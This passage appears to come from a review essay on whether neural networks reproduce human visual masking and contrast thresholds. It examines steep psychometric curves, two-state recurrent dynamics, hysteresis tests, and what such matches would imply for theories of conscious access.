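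Since then, the difference in accuracy between people and networks has shrunk. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that models now outperform people on some kinds of degraded image. The remaining difference is partly in which images they get wrong. The paper measures this with error consistency, which is 0 if a model and a person share no more errors than expected by chance and 1 if they fail on exactly the same images. Blurring the images before giving them to an OpenCLIP model raised its error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37.

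The best amount of blur roughly matched human contrast sensitivity for images shown for 200 milliseconds. A simple filter in front of an unchanged network can therefore make the network's errors more like people's.

### What sets the threshold?

In people, the threshold depends largely on early filtering and internal noise. The optics of the eye blur fine detail, and inhibition between neurons reduces the response to gradual changes in brightness. Noise in the eye and brain makes a weak response hard to tell from no response.

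Most trained networks have no such noise, so a sufficiently precise readout can detect even a tiny difference between the responses to a faint pattern and a blank. The threshold may depend on how precisely the computer stores numbers. Ordinary image files have 256 brightness levels, and near the middle of the range, neighbouring levels differ by a contrast of about 0.8% on a standard display. Rounding can erase a fainter grating before it reaches the network. Cai and colleagues therefore gave the networks floating-point values, which allow much finer differences.

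Researchers can also add noise, but the amount they choose then partly determines the threshold. If a layer's response is proportional to contrast, doubling the noise added to it doubles the contrast needed to reach a given d′. Changing the cut-off for a distance or the wording of a question can also move the threshold without changing the network.

Training also affects contrast sensitivity. In *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021), Li and colleagues trained networks to remove the kinds of blur and noise that arise in the eye. The networks developed human-like sensitivity curves, and shallow networks resembled people more than deeper ones did. But the study tested contrasts from 0.07 to 0.6, well above the lowest human thresholds. People's perception depends much less on spatial frequency at higher contrasts, so curves measured there may be a poor guide to detection. Cai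 and colleagues later tested contrasts as low as 0.001 and measured detection separately from matching.

Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, built a filter for each of 56 people with low vision from their contrast sensitivity and eye-chart results. Each filter removed the detail that the person could not see and added noise at the threshold. In five of seven multimodal models, the average limit for reading filtered sentences was within about one eye-chart line of the people's average. The filters were much less accurate for individuals, partly because they could not represent damage to the centre of vision.

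Chen also compared blurring photographs with telling models that they had blurred vision. Blurring the photographs made object recognition worse, and in seven of the 14 models the drop was as large as in people. Telling the models that they had blurred vision had no effect on any of them. The models included Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

### Slope and late activity

None of these studies reports a network's threshold together with the slope of its psychometric function and the responses of its late layers near that threshold. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues fitted β, which controls the slope, but reported only thresholds and sensitivities. They treated the models as observers and did not record their internal activity.

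Two curves can have the same threshold but very different slopes. A Weibull curve with a β of 1 gives 29% "yes" answers at half the threshold contrast and 75% at twice the threshold, while one with a β of 3 gives 8% and over 99%. Each pattern in the multimodal study was a new sample of noise, so the slope would partly reflect differences between images.

The scores that Cai and colleagues used depend only on the order of the distances, so they cannot show how steeply a network's response rises with contrast. A network whose response grew gradually could score the same as one whose response jumped at the threshold. Akbarinia and colleagues compared layers and found human-like sensitivity at early layers in some networks and at later ones in others. But they measured how well a trained classifier could detect the grating, which does not show how the layer's own response grows with contrast.

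*Comparing CNNs and the brain* examined how network responses changed with contrast. As contrast rose, responses in some layers, especially late ones, levelled off more for images with the mix of coarse and fine detail found in nature. The researchers did not relate this to a detection threshold.

In a fuller experiment, researchers would add a fixed amount of noise to a network, train one readout to detect a grating, and record every layer at contrasts around the threshold. They could then compare the layers' curves and sort trials at a single contrast by whether the readout detected the grating, much as Lozito and colleagues did with patients. They would not have to separate the responses to two images, as they would in a masking experiment. In a recurrent network, they could also test whether detected gratings produce stronger or longer-lasting activity at later time steps, which a steep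 slope alone cannot show.

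## Does a steep curve show an all-or-none transition?

A steep curve does not show that a system has two states, because an observer whose evidence grows smoothly can produce the same curve by comparing that evidence with a fixed cut-off. A two-state system can also produce a fairly gentle curve. To tell the two kinds of system apart, researchers need to look at single trials, at what happens after the stimulus has gone, and at whether the response depends on the system's starting point.

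### A steep curve from a single state

Suppose that an observer gathers evidence about a masked target. The average amount is SOA/16.5, with the SOA in milliseconds, so every extra 16.5 milliseconds adds one unit. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises or lowers the total on each trial, and the observer answers "seen" if the total is above 3. The probability of that answer is

P("seen") = Φ(SOA/16.5 − 3)

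where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| SOA | Average evidence | "Seen" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5 ms | 1 | 2% |
| 33 ms | 2 | 16% |
| 49.5 ms | 3 | 50% |
| 66 ms | 4 | 84% |
| 82.5 ms | 5 | 98% |

This looks much like the human curve for masked digits, and it easily passes the nonlinearity test from that experiment. The middle rise is 68 points and the outer rises total 27, so D is about 41. But if we apply the test to the average evidence, the middle rise is 2 and the outer rises total 2, so D is 0, which means the S-shape comes entirely from the cut-off.

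In the digit experiment, a late brain wave, the P3, also passed the test. A cut-off on the spoken or keyed answer can't explain that result, because the wave is not a yes-or-no answer. However, a brain response could follow an S-curve on every trial, with intermediate stimuli producing intermediate responses. Its average would then pass the test even without a second state.

Sorting identical trials by report doesn't solve the problem either. At an SOA of 49.5 milliseconds, the imaginary observer's evidence varies along a single continuum, but it averages 3.8 on "seen" trials and 2.2 on the others because the cut-off divides the trials into a high half and a low half. Any activity that carries the evidence would therefore differ, on average, between seen and unseen trials.

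### A unit that can have two states

A single recurrent unit shows what a real second state looks like. Its activity x follows the rule

x(t+1) = tanh(w x(t) + I)

The function tanh keeps the activity between −1 and 1, and the weight w sets how strongly the activity at one step affects the next. The unit starts at −0.3 and receives an input I of 0.5 for k time steps, then no input.

| Steps of input (k) | w = 2: final activity | w = 0.5: one step after the input ends | w = 0.5: final activity |
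|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.96 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.96 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.96 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.96 | 0.33 | 0 |

With w = 2, one extra step of input reverses the outcome. With w = 0.5, extra input makes the response a little larger, but the response then fades regardless of its size.

The difference depends on whether w is above 1. Tanh hardly changes small values, so once the input has ended, each update multiplies small activity by about w. With w = 2, small values double until tanh limits them. The activity stops changing only where x = tanh(2x), which is at −0.96, 0 and +0.96. The outer two values are stable, meaning that the unit returns to them after a small disturbance. Zero is unstable, and the activity moves from just below it to −0.96 and from just above it to +0.96. One step of input leaves the unit at −0.10, so it falls to −0.96, while two steps leave it at 0.29, so it rises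 to +0.96. With w = 0.5, the activity stops changing only at zero, and small values halve at every step.

The unit with w = 2 can also produce a smooth psychometric function if its starting value varies from trial to trial, say with a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. One step of input is enough to send the unit to the high state if it starts above −0.25, two steps if it starts above −0.38, and three if it starts above −0.45. It therefore ends in the high state on 31% of trials after one step, 78% after two and 93% after three. Every trial ends near −0.96 or +0.96, but the average over trials rises with each added step. The gradual curve in the later repeat of the digit experiment therefore doesn't rule out two states.

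Tagliazucchi (2017), in *The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology*, shows the same thing in a larger model, which simulates activity spreading through 998 regions of the human cortex, connected according to brain scans. A region becomes active if its active neighbours provide enough input, and then takes a random time to recover. Activity that starts in one region either sustains itself or dies out. When two signals started in the same region one after the other, the second was more likely to sustain itself if the delay between them was longer. Tagliazucchi compares this to the human masking curve. But in the simulation the first signal blocks the second, whereas a backward mask comes after the target it hides.

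### Three signs of a second state

The two examples suggest three better tests. The first is to look for two peaks in the distribution of single-trial activity. Suppose a two-state observer gives the same percentages of "seen" answers as the observer with the cut-off. Its activity averages 0 in the low state and 5 in the high state, again with noise of standard deviation 1. Near the threshold, the two states are about equally common, so the activity has two peaks. The overall standard deviation of its activity is 1.2, 2.1, 2.7, 2.1 and 1.2 across the five SOAs. For the observer with the cut-off, the standard deviation of the evidence is 1 at every SOA.

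This test can miss a real second state, because two equally common bell curves of the same width merge into one peak if their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. It can also find two peaks when the underlying evidence is graded, because a steep or saturating function can push the outputs towards the extremes. For example, many networks use a logistic function to turn their evidence into a probability. If the evidence follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4, 58% of the probabilities lie below 10% or above 90%. Human rating scales could have a similar effect if people prefer the ends of the scale.

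The second test is whether activity persists after the stimulus ends. It does with w = 2 but not with w = 0.5. Persistence alone doesn't show a second state, because a unit that adds up its inputs without loss would hold every value equally well. Activity must also settle at a few separate levels, regardless of small differences in the stimulus.

The third test is hysteresis, in which the response to a stimulus depends on what came before. Suppose that the unit with w = 2 has settled in its low state and we raise I very slowly. Rearranging the update rule for a unit that has stopped changing gives

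I = atanh(x) − 2x

where atanh is the inverse of tanh. For a unit in the low state, the right-hand side is never greater than 0.53. Above that input, the low state no longer exists and the unit jumps to the high one. If we then lower the input, the unit stays high until I falls to −0.53. Between those values, the same input can go with either state. An input of 0.5 therefore switches a unit that starts at −0.3 but can never switch one that has settled near −0.96.

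A system that responds slowly can appear to show hysteresis because it lags behind its input. Changing the input more slowly distinguishes lag from hysteresis. The gap between the two switching points shrinks towards zero if it comes from lag, but some of it remains, however slow the change, if it comes from two stable states.

### Two-peaked responses in people

Sergent and colleagues used trial-to-trial variability to look for two states in the human brain. Twenty people listened for vowels in continuous noise. The vowels were played at five loudness levels around the threshold, and some trials had no vowel. In one session, participants named each vowel and rated its audibility on a continuous scale. In another, they heard the same sounds while doing unrelated tasks.

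Near the threshold, the audibility ratings had two peaks, one at about 0% and one above 50%. In every participant, the ratings varied most near the threshold.

The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish brain activity on trials with the loudest vowel from activity on trials with no vowel. They measured the response on each trial using the classifier's raw output, before it was converted to a yes-or-no decision. For roughly the first 200 milliseconds, the spread of this measure was flat or rose slightly with loudness, but after that it was greatest near the threshold. The average response was already nonlinear from 150 milliseconds, so a test based on averages could have dated the transition too early.

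They compared a two-state model with a graded model whose average could follow an S-curve, and concluded that the brain's response splits into two from about 250 to 300 milliseconds. They also report signs of this split when people had no task involving the sounds. This model comparison is better evidence for two states than a steep curve is, because it uses the distribution of responses and not only their average.

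Van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, reanalysed these recordings. The main pattern held up for the session with the vowel task, and the two-state model's advantage was most stable between 435 and 495 milliseconds. But the advantage was small, and at those times the two-state model did better in only 12 to 14 of the 20 participants. On average, it gave responses left out of the fitting about 0.3% more probability than the graded model did. In the session without the vowel task, the graded model ranked highest from 225 to 645 milliseconds, although no result there remained significant after correction for the number of time points.

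Differences in timing between trials can also favor a two-state model. If a graded response arrives slightly earlier on some trials than on others, a measurement at one fixed moment will record it at different stages. This adds variability, which a simple graded model can't account for but a two-state model can. When van Rooyen let both models vary in timing and size, the two-state model still did slightly better on average, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The method had also failed two of the checks set in advance, so this comparison can't settle whether the response is graded or all-or-none.

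The peak in variability remains hard to explain, since neither the two-state models nor the graded models seem to capture the variability fully. The peak was present throughout the period that van Rooyen examined, but it appeared in at most 3% of the sets of recordings simulated from the fitted two-state models and was about as rare in those simulated from the graded models.

### When different items look like different states

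Van Rooyen's paper mainly aims to apply this two-state test to a language model. Because a trained network has no trial-to-trial variation of its own, the proposed experiment varies the input. Each text contains between zero and eight clues about an unnamed concept, such as an animal. A classifier measures how strongly one layer responds, and the statistical test checks whether the responses at each number of clues are graded or fall into two states.

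Different concepts can need different numbers of clues. Suppose the responses to two concepts follow logistic curves with a slope parameter of 1, one reaching its halfway point at two clues and the other at six. At four clues, the first response is 0.88 and the second is 0.12. Pooling trials from both concepts at that point gives a distribution of responses with two peaks, even though the response to each concept rises smoothly through the values in between.

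To measure how often this causes mistakes, van Rooyen simulated 12,000 sets of graded data. The two models from the human study, used unchanged, wrongly indicated two states in 989 of them. Almost all these errors came from two of the twelve settings. The setting with the widest spread of thresholds between concepts produced 651 errors in 1,000 sets, and the setting where response variability differed most between concepts produced 337.

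The adapted test is fairer to the graded explanation because it lets concepts differ in threshold or variability, allows skewed distributions, and scores each model on concepts that were not used to fit it. Van Rooyen ran this test and two standard ones on the graded data and on 600 simulated datasets that did have two states.

| Test | Graded sets reported as two-state (of 12,000) | Two-state sets detected (of 600) |
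|---|---|---|
| Adapted test | 0 | 599 |
| Dip test, which looks for more than one peak | 0 | 18 |
| Whether two bell curves fit better than one | 5,577 | 412 |

The dip test missed almost every real second state, probably because the two peaks had merged, while the comparison of bell curves wrongly classified many graded sets as two-state. Van Rooyen also fitted a logistic curve to the average response in each set. The curve's typical steepness ranged from 0.68 to 1.67 for the graded settings and from 1.36 to 1.61 for the two-state ones. The second range lies inside the first, so steepness could not identify the two-state data.

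The adapted test's record is less impressive than it looks, because the graded data came from the same family of models that the test fits and none of the sets was a borderline case. The test's uncertainty intervals were also too narrow at six of the twelve graded settings, so van Rooyen doesn't yet consider it fit for a final result. A trial run on a real language model, with 16 concepts at one layer, favoured the graded explanation, but it was meant only to check that the procedure worked.

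### Steepness across the layers of a language model

*The Ignition Index* proposes steepness itself as a measure of ignition. The study trained a simple classifier at every layer of 12 language models to recover information about a sentence, such as whether it was grammatical. It then fitted the classifier's accuracy at layer ℓ with

A(ℓ) = A_min + (A_max − A_min) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here A_min and A_max are the lowest and highest accuracy, ℓ₀ is the layer where accuracy is halfway between them, and β is the index. The study varied signal strength by replacing some words with meaningless placeholders.

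The average index was 130.0 for standard transformers and 68.7 for two Mamba models, which carry a running state through the text instead of using attention to look back at earlier words directly. Shuffling the labels, which left no real pattern for the classifiers to find, reduced the average across the models from 113.1 to 11.8. The index therefore depends on information in the model, not only on the flexibility of the classifier.

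Another model, Huginn, passes its activity through the same block of layers many times. Its index was 111.0 across layers and 234.8 across repetitions of the block. Measuring across repetitions is closer to measuring over time.

But these numbers are weak evidence of how many states there are. The human curve shows how a response changes with the strength or timing of a stimulus, while this curve shows how accuracy changes from layer to layer for inputs of fixed strength. A system with one state can also change quickly. The recurrent unit with w = 0.5 has only one state, yet it completes nearly 90% of its rise within two steps of the input's arrival.

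Some of the fitted curves are also too steep for the data to measure. According to the paper, accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% of its range over a distance of 4.39/β, and in 23% of the fits β hit the study's upper limit of 300. At that limit, the climb takes less than one layer in every model in the study, even if we treat the model's whole depth as one unit, and accuracy is measured only at whole layers. Many of these fits came from heavily corrupted inputs, where accuracy was near chance and there was little rise to fit.

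To allow for graded alternatives, the study plan called for comparing the S-curve with a straight line and a sudden step, and for treating the result as "consistent with both graded ignition and a true step" unless the step fitted clearly better. Stronger signals were also expected to give steeper curves, but they did not do so consistently. The paper describes the index as a structural analogue of ignition and acknowledges that layers don't capture activity that sustains itself over time.

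### Hysteresis in recurrent vision networks

Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021) provide more direct evidence about vision networks in *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*. They tested three small networks, one with lateral loops, one with top-down loops and one with both. They trained the networks to recognise handwritten digits, always showing each image unchanged for 21 time steps.

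The researchers then used another network to create 45 sequences, one for each pair of digits, in which one digit gradually turned into the other over 40 images. They fed each sequence to the recurrent networks forwards and backwards, one image per time step. A feedforward network would produce the same output for each image in both directions.

All 45 sequences produced hysteresis. The networks kept to the earlier digit for longer, so the switch came at a different image in each direction. The gap between the two switching points averaged 9.4 images with lateral loops, 8.9 with top-down loops and 5.9 with both. These averages cover only the sequences that Ernst and colleagues describe as bistable, about half of them. In the other half, the network gave a third digit along the way. Sequences that faded one digit into another gave similar results.

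A bistable sequence in this sense has only two answers, which doesn't prove that the network has two stable states. If the delay was the same in both directions, a gap of 9.4 images means that the network switched about five steps late each way. A slow network with a single stable state might do that too. Ernst and colleagues found that a simple lagging filter could not reproduce the curves, which makes a plain delay less likely. But they changed the image at every step, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would remain in a slower sequence. A decisive version would hold the sequence at an image inside the gap. If the network has two stable states, it should keep giving one answer after a forward sequence and the other after a backward one.

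The result is still relevant to masking because it shows that a recurrent network trained only to classify still images can develop a tendency to keep an earlier interpretation. Ernst and colleagues suspect that this tendency would limit how well such networks recognise rapid sequences of images, much as masking limits people.

### Testing a masked vision network

Researchers could apply all three tests to a masked network. To look for two peaks, they would choose one target, one mask and an SOA near the network's threshold for that target. They would add a small, fixed amount of noise to the units and run the same trial perhaps a thousand times. At every stage and time step, they would measure how far the activity had moved from its usual pattern for the mask alone towards its pattern for a clearly visible target. They would repeat this at several SOAs to see whether these measurements vary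 most from trial to trial near the threshold.

Researchers should analyse each target separately, because masked pictures differ greatly in difficulty and pooling them at one SOA would repeat the mistake van Rooyen found with concepts. They should also measure activity before the final conversion into probabilities, because that step can create two peaks by itself. They should then run the whole analysis on simulated graded data to find out how often it wrongly reports two states.

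To test persistence, researchers would replace the mask with a blank image and track the network's activity for many steps after showing targets for different durations. BLresnet34 soon lost pictures after they disappeared, so it resembles the fading unit with w = 0.5 more than the unit with w = 2. However, the blank may push the network out of a state it would otherwise keep. A fairer test would also include trials in which the image fades out gradually or the lower layers send no new signal.

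Testing for hysteresis needs a different design because an SOA can't rise and fall within a single trial. Researchers could blend the target with the mask and slowly change the proportions, first from target to mask and then back. They would repeat this while holding each blend for one step, then two, four, eight and so on. If the gap between the two switching points keeps shrinking as the holds get longer, the gap is due to lag.

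Researchers can also run a test on networks that is not possible in a living brain. They save the activity of every unit at the moment the mask arrives, in one trial where the network recognises the target and one where it fails. They mix the two patterns in different proportions, restart the network from each mixture and show it the same mask. If the network has two states, small differences near the tipping point grow and the outcome jumps at some proportion, whereas in a graded network the outcome changes smoothly.

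*Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception* reports that, in humans, the brain's response to a stimulus still converged on the course associated with conscious perception despite small differences in activity beforehand. Large differences could send it on a different course, associated with unconscious processing. These responses were temporary, so a network that resembled the brain would not need to stay in its high state indefinitely. It would be enough for similar starting points to lead to one of two distinct courses, even if both eventually faded.

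AlexNet with a Hopfield layer would be a useful check on these methods because its stored patterns are stable states by design. A test that fails to detect them would be too insensitive to use on other networks. A feedforward network would provide the opposite check because it can't show persistence or hysteresis, and any two-peaked activity in it must come from a single pass. Researchers could then use both results to interpret those from networks such as BLresnet34, whose recurrent connections were trained on ordinary image recognition.

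## Would matching human curves show conscious access?

No. A network that matched human curves would fail under the same conditions as people, but the match alone would not show conscious access. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with four premises:

1. In people, the curve of accuracy against SOA shows when a masked target reaches conscious access.
2. A network produces the same curve.
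3. Two systems that produce the same curve do so through the same kind of process.
4. Having that process is enough for conscious access, whether in a brain or in a computer.

If all four were true, the network would have conscious access to the targets it recognised. So far, masked networks have reproduced only parts of the human pattern. It is also doubtful that the same curve means the same process, because blended images, weak early signals and a fixed cut-off can each produce a curve like the human one. Whether accuracy is a good guide to access, and whether any such process would be enough for access, depends on research on people and on theories of consciousness.

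### Equal accuracy with different awareness

Researchers score networks on accuracy, but they infer conscious access in people mainly from reports. Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, tried to change the reports while keeping accuracy constant. They showed participants a square or a diamond, followed by a metacontrast mask. Participants said which shape it was, then whether they had seen it or guessed.

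Accuracy with this kind of mask can follow a U-shaped curve, so two different SOAs can produce the same accuracy. People were about equally accurate at 33 and 100 milliseconds, but they reported seeing the shape less often at 33. Lau and Passingham called this "relative blindsight". In brain scans, greater awareness was associated with activity in area 46, part of the prefrontal cortex. If Lau and Passingham are right, a network that matches human accuracy at both SOAs could correspond to either level of awareness.

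Jannati and Di Lollo (2012) argue in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking* that people were judging different things at the two SOAs. At 33 milliseconds, the visual system merges the target and the mask into one image, in which four small black triangles of background remain visible. People can work out the shape from the triangles without seeing it. At 100 milliseconds, they see the shape directly.

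Jannati and Di Lollo first repeated the experiment with 30 students and found the same effect at SOAs of 35 and 105 milliseconds. They then showed 22 people a new target, two columns of dots with one dot missing, and a mask of further dots on either side, and asked which column had the gap. Merging the target and mask gives no extra clue to the answer. Accuracy was about equal at SOAs of 28 and 250 milliseconds, and also at 56 and 112. This time, people also reported seeing the target about equally often at both SOAs in each pair, but an experiment of this size could have missed a small difference.

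A third experiment changed only the instructions. Eleven new participants were told to answer "seen" if they thought they saw the target, rather than if they actually saw it. They reported seeing the target far more often than the previous group, but were no more accurate.

Researchers disagree about relative blindsight. FORRT's replication atlas lists one successful repeat, by Maniscalco and Lau in 2016. Balsdon and Azzopardi report in *Absolute and relative blindsight* that the effect disappeared when they measured performance with a forced-choice task free of response bias. Bias matters because people who favour one answer more strongly at one SOA than at another can get the same percentage right at both, even if their sensitivity to the target differs.

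The wider question is whether people can identify a target better than chance without being aware of it. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* describes an experiment by Peters and Lau in which a tilted patch appeared among masks in one of two intervals. People judged the tilt in both intervals and bet on their answers. The thresholds for accuracy and confidence were similar, so the experiment showed no sign of accurate answers without awareness. But *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* argues that many such procedures are too conservative and could miss unconscious perception if it exists.

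Accuracy is still not a safe guide to access in a network. If Jannati and Di Lollo are right, people reached the same accuracy by using different features, and a network could do so too. It could learn to use the triangles and match the human curve at 33 milliseconds without representing a square. Even if accuracy and awareness always rose together in people, a network might have the accuracy without the awareness.

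### Accuracy and visibility from the same evidence

Adding a visibility readout to the network would not settle whether it has conscious access, because the same evidence can produce both a name for the target and a visibility report. King and Dehaene (2014), in *A model of subjective report and objective discrimination as categorical decisions*, treat naming a target and reporting its visibility as two decisions about the same internal evidence. The decisions have different sets of possible answers, so they divide up the evidence differently and can disagree.

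Suppose, for example, that an observer has to decide whether a masked digit was a 4 or a 6. On each trial it receives two numbers, the evidence for a 4 and the evidence for a 6. The number for the digit that appeared averages 1.5 and the other averages 0, both with noise of standard deviation 1. The observer names the digit with more evidence, but answers "seen" only if at least one number is above 2.

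This observer names 86% of the digits correctly but reports seeing only 32% of them. It is still right on 81% of the trials it reports as unseen. Lowering the cut-off from 2 to 1 raises "seen" reports to 74% and leaves accuracy at 86%, much as the change of instructions did in the dot experiment. The observer has no loops and no ignition. A feedforward network with two readouts could therefore answer accurately about "unseen" targets, which is a feature of human masking.

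King and Dehaene used their model to predict a new result, which they tested by showing people symbols at the threshold of visibility that lay at different points between two familiar ones. When people did not see the symbol, their answers shifted almost linearly as it changed from one familiar symbol to the other. When they did see it, their answers switched all-or-none. Researchers could run this test on a network with a visibility readout. But a decision model was enough to predict the result in people, so a network could reproduce it without igniting.

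A supporter of workspace theory can reply that the model describes the decisions, not the brain activity behind them, and that ignition may be how the brain decides a target was there. That is a fair reply, but it means the evidence for ignition has to come from brain activity rather than from participants' answers.

Researchers also can't assume that a network's confidence corresponds to visibility. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, found that the two don't always correspond even in people.

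### What each theory requires

Even if a network's activity resembled the brain's, and its answers resembled people's, proponents of different theories of consciousness would still disagree about what the resemblance meant.

Recurrent processing theory has the fewest requirements. According to Kozuch, who defends it, consciousness requires only the right kind of feedback loops between visual areas. On this theory, a mask that interrupts such loops in a network disrupts a process that matters for consciousness, even if no other system would have received the result. BLresnet34 may still not qualify, because its loops are all lateral, meaning they stay within a layer.

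One objection is that very small networks would qualify as conscious. The digit-recognition network of Spoerer and colleagues has top-down loops and fewer than 40,000 adjustable parameters, and few people would call it conscious. A defender can answer that the loops must be of the right kind, which in Lamme's account means that they bind scattered features into organised objects. Researchers would then have to show that a network's loops do this, for example by separating a figure from its background, and a masking curve can't show that.

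Under global workspace theory, a content must reach many systems to be consciously accessed, but an ordinary image classifier has one readout and one task. A defender of the classifier could reply that a system can broadcast only to the parts it has, so the classifier has access on a small scale. The workspace theorist's best answer is that a workspace selects one content among many and makes it usable for whatever task comes up, and a system with a single task has nothing to select or share. The theory doesn't rule out conscious access in machines that have a suitable architecture.

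Higher-order theories hold that a visual state becomes conscious when the brain represents that state again, and Kozuch's summary places this second representation in the prefrontal cortex. The activity that Lau and Passingham found in area 46 fits this view, although their two conditions used different SOAs and therefore different displays. An ordinary classifier doesn't monitor its own states. But if any layer that encodes an earlier layer's activity counted as a second representation, every deep network would qualify. The theories therefore need a stricter definition of a second representation before anyone can apply them to a network.

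According to integrated information theory, performing the right function is not enough for consciousness. *Illuminating consciousness* explains that the theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, which arises in any system with recurrent causal structure, whether or not it is a brain. A recurrent network and its unrolled feedforward version would produce identical curves, but under the theory they would differ in consciousness. The theory also applies to the causal structure of the physical system, so consciousness would depend on the computer chip, not the program.

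Critics reply that human reports are outputs too. If two systems with the same outputs can differ in consciousness, no experiment based on reports could confirm the theory. Its defenders can answer that reports are trustworthy in people, whose brains are alike, and that researchers can then extend a theory supported by human evidence to other systems.

Part of this disagreement is about experience rather than access. A supporter of integrated information theory could accept that a network has access and still deny that it experiences anything.

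### Does the late signal reflect seeing or reporting?

The late brain response that networks are supposed to reproduce may have little to do with seeing. In the digit experiment, only the P3 wave switched on when the digit became visible, but participants had to answer on every trial. People can categorise a target, remember it and prepare a response to it only when they see it.

In a no-report experiment, people see the same stimuli without having to judge them. In 2020, Michael Cohen, Michael Pitts and colleagues found that the P3b, the part of the P3 that earlier studies had linked to awareness, disappeared under these conditions. Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024), in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, then tested SOAs of 17, 33, 50, 67 and 83 milliseconds. A face appeared for 8 milliseconds, followed by two masks of 100 milliseconds each.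 The researchers set the contrast of the faces for each participant so that the participant would see about half the faces at the middle SOA.

In one half of the experiment, people reported whether they saw a face. In the other half, they pressed a button when they saw a green ring, which appeared equally often with and without a face. The faces appeared where people were looking but were irrelevant to this task.

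People reported seeing 1%, 4%, 58%, 89% and 95% of the faces at SOAs of 17, 33, 50, 67 and 83 milliseconds. Before collecting the main data, the researchers set four criteria for judging whether a brain response followed this curve. The response had to differ little between 17 and 33 milliseconds, rise from 33 to 50, rise again from 50 to 67, and differ little between 67 and 83. The table shows results for the main sample of 25 people, except for the last row, which adds 15 people from an earlier stage.

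| Brain response | When people reported faces | When they looked for rings |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (100–140 ms) | Grew, mostly at short SOAs | Grew, mostly at short SOAs |
| N170 (140–200 ms) | Did not follow the curve | Did not follow the curve |
| Frontal N2 (250–290 ms) | Did not follow the curve | Met all four criteria |
| P3b (300–500 ms) | Met three of the four criteria | Absent |
| Late, sustained pattern of activity | Present from an SOA of 50 ms | Absent |

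The frontal N2 is the best candidate for a response tied to seeing. It appears after the visual responses that supporters of recurrent processing theory usually cite and before the P3b. It may not be the same wave as the N2 in the digit experiment, which began earlier and did not follow the S-curve.

If the N2 reflects seeing, it should also have followed the curve when people reported the faces. Cohen and colleagues think the P3b overlapped with the N2 and hid it. The N2 came closer to the expected curve in the group with the smaller P3b, but the researchers had not planned this analysis and describe it as far from definitive. They also looked for the peak in trial-to-trial variability that Sergent and colleagues had found near the threshold for sounds. They found weak signs of it around 250 to 350 milliseconds in the ring task and none when people reported faces.

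The larger problem is that nobody knows how many faces people saw while they were looking for rings. If they saw fewer, that could be why the P3b vanished. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, found that people's experience of a stimulus was degraded when they didn't have to report it. But in a second experiment, degraded experience did not change the size of the P3b, which makes this explanation less likely. *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* objects that an earlier no-report study checked what people had seen only with a questionnaire after 600 trials. People may also think about or silently name a stimulus when nobody asks them to, so a no-report task can't remove all the later processing.

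Workspace theorists can accept that the P3b, which had been the best-known marker of conscious access, reflects reporting and still keep the rest of the theory. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* distinguishes access for an immediate report from conscious access in general, where a person could report the content if asked. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the N2 might mark a minimal form of access, which later stages stabilise if the task needs it.

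A large test of two rival theories also produced mixed results. In Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, supporters of both theories and a neutral group agreed on the design and predictions in advance. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* summarises the results from 256 participants, whose brain activity the researchers measured with fMRI, MEG or electrodes inside the brain.

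Workspace theory predicted a second ignition in the prefrontal cortex when the picture disappeared, because the content of the workspace should change then, but the researchers didn't find one. Other regions responded strongly to the picture's disappearance, and the same prefrontal sites had responded to its appearance, so insensitive recordings can't explain the result. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchrony within the back of the brain, which the researchers didn't find either.

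The researchers did not declare a winner. Supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data, and supporters of integrated information theory took them as evidence that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. Yang (2026) writes in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* that both sides could claim partial vindication. One possible defence of workspace theory is that a picture's disappearance may not become a separate conscious content if nothing depends on it.

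The test bears only indirectly on masking because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, it had no condition in which people failed to see the stimulus. It therefore can't show whether frontal activity distinguishes seen from unseen targets, but it does weaken the claim that every change in conscious content produces a burst of frontal activity.

The reporting problem is worse for networks than for people. A classifier that has to answer on every trial is always in the report condition, so its late activity may reflect only the choice of a label. To rule this out, researchers need a network that performs at least two tasks, so that they can show it a target that is irrelevant to the current task.

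### Agents with a workspace and a self-monitor

Ordinary classifiers lack parts that some theories require, but researchers can build those parts and see what they do. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, did this with simple agents that move around a small grid. One agent had a workspace with four memory slots, and the part that chose its actions received the contents of all four. A second agent also had a self-model, a module that summarised the agent's internal state and supplied its confidence. Phua states that none of the agents is conscious.

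Removing the self-model barely changed the agent's accuracy, which was 88.5% with it and 88.2% without it, averaged over 20 trained copies. But the agent's confidence no longer predicted whether it was correct. Phua measured the probability that the agent was more confident on a randomly chosen correct trial than on a randomly chosen incorrect one, and it fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance.

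The design largely guaranteed this result. The confidence output received information only from the self-model, while the actions bypassed the self-model, so removing it had to make confidence uninformative and could hardly affect accuracy. Even so, the result clearly shows that a network's ability to monitor itself can't be judged from its accuracy.

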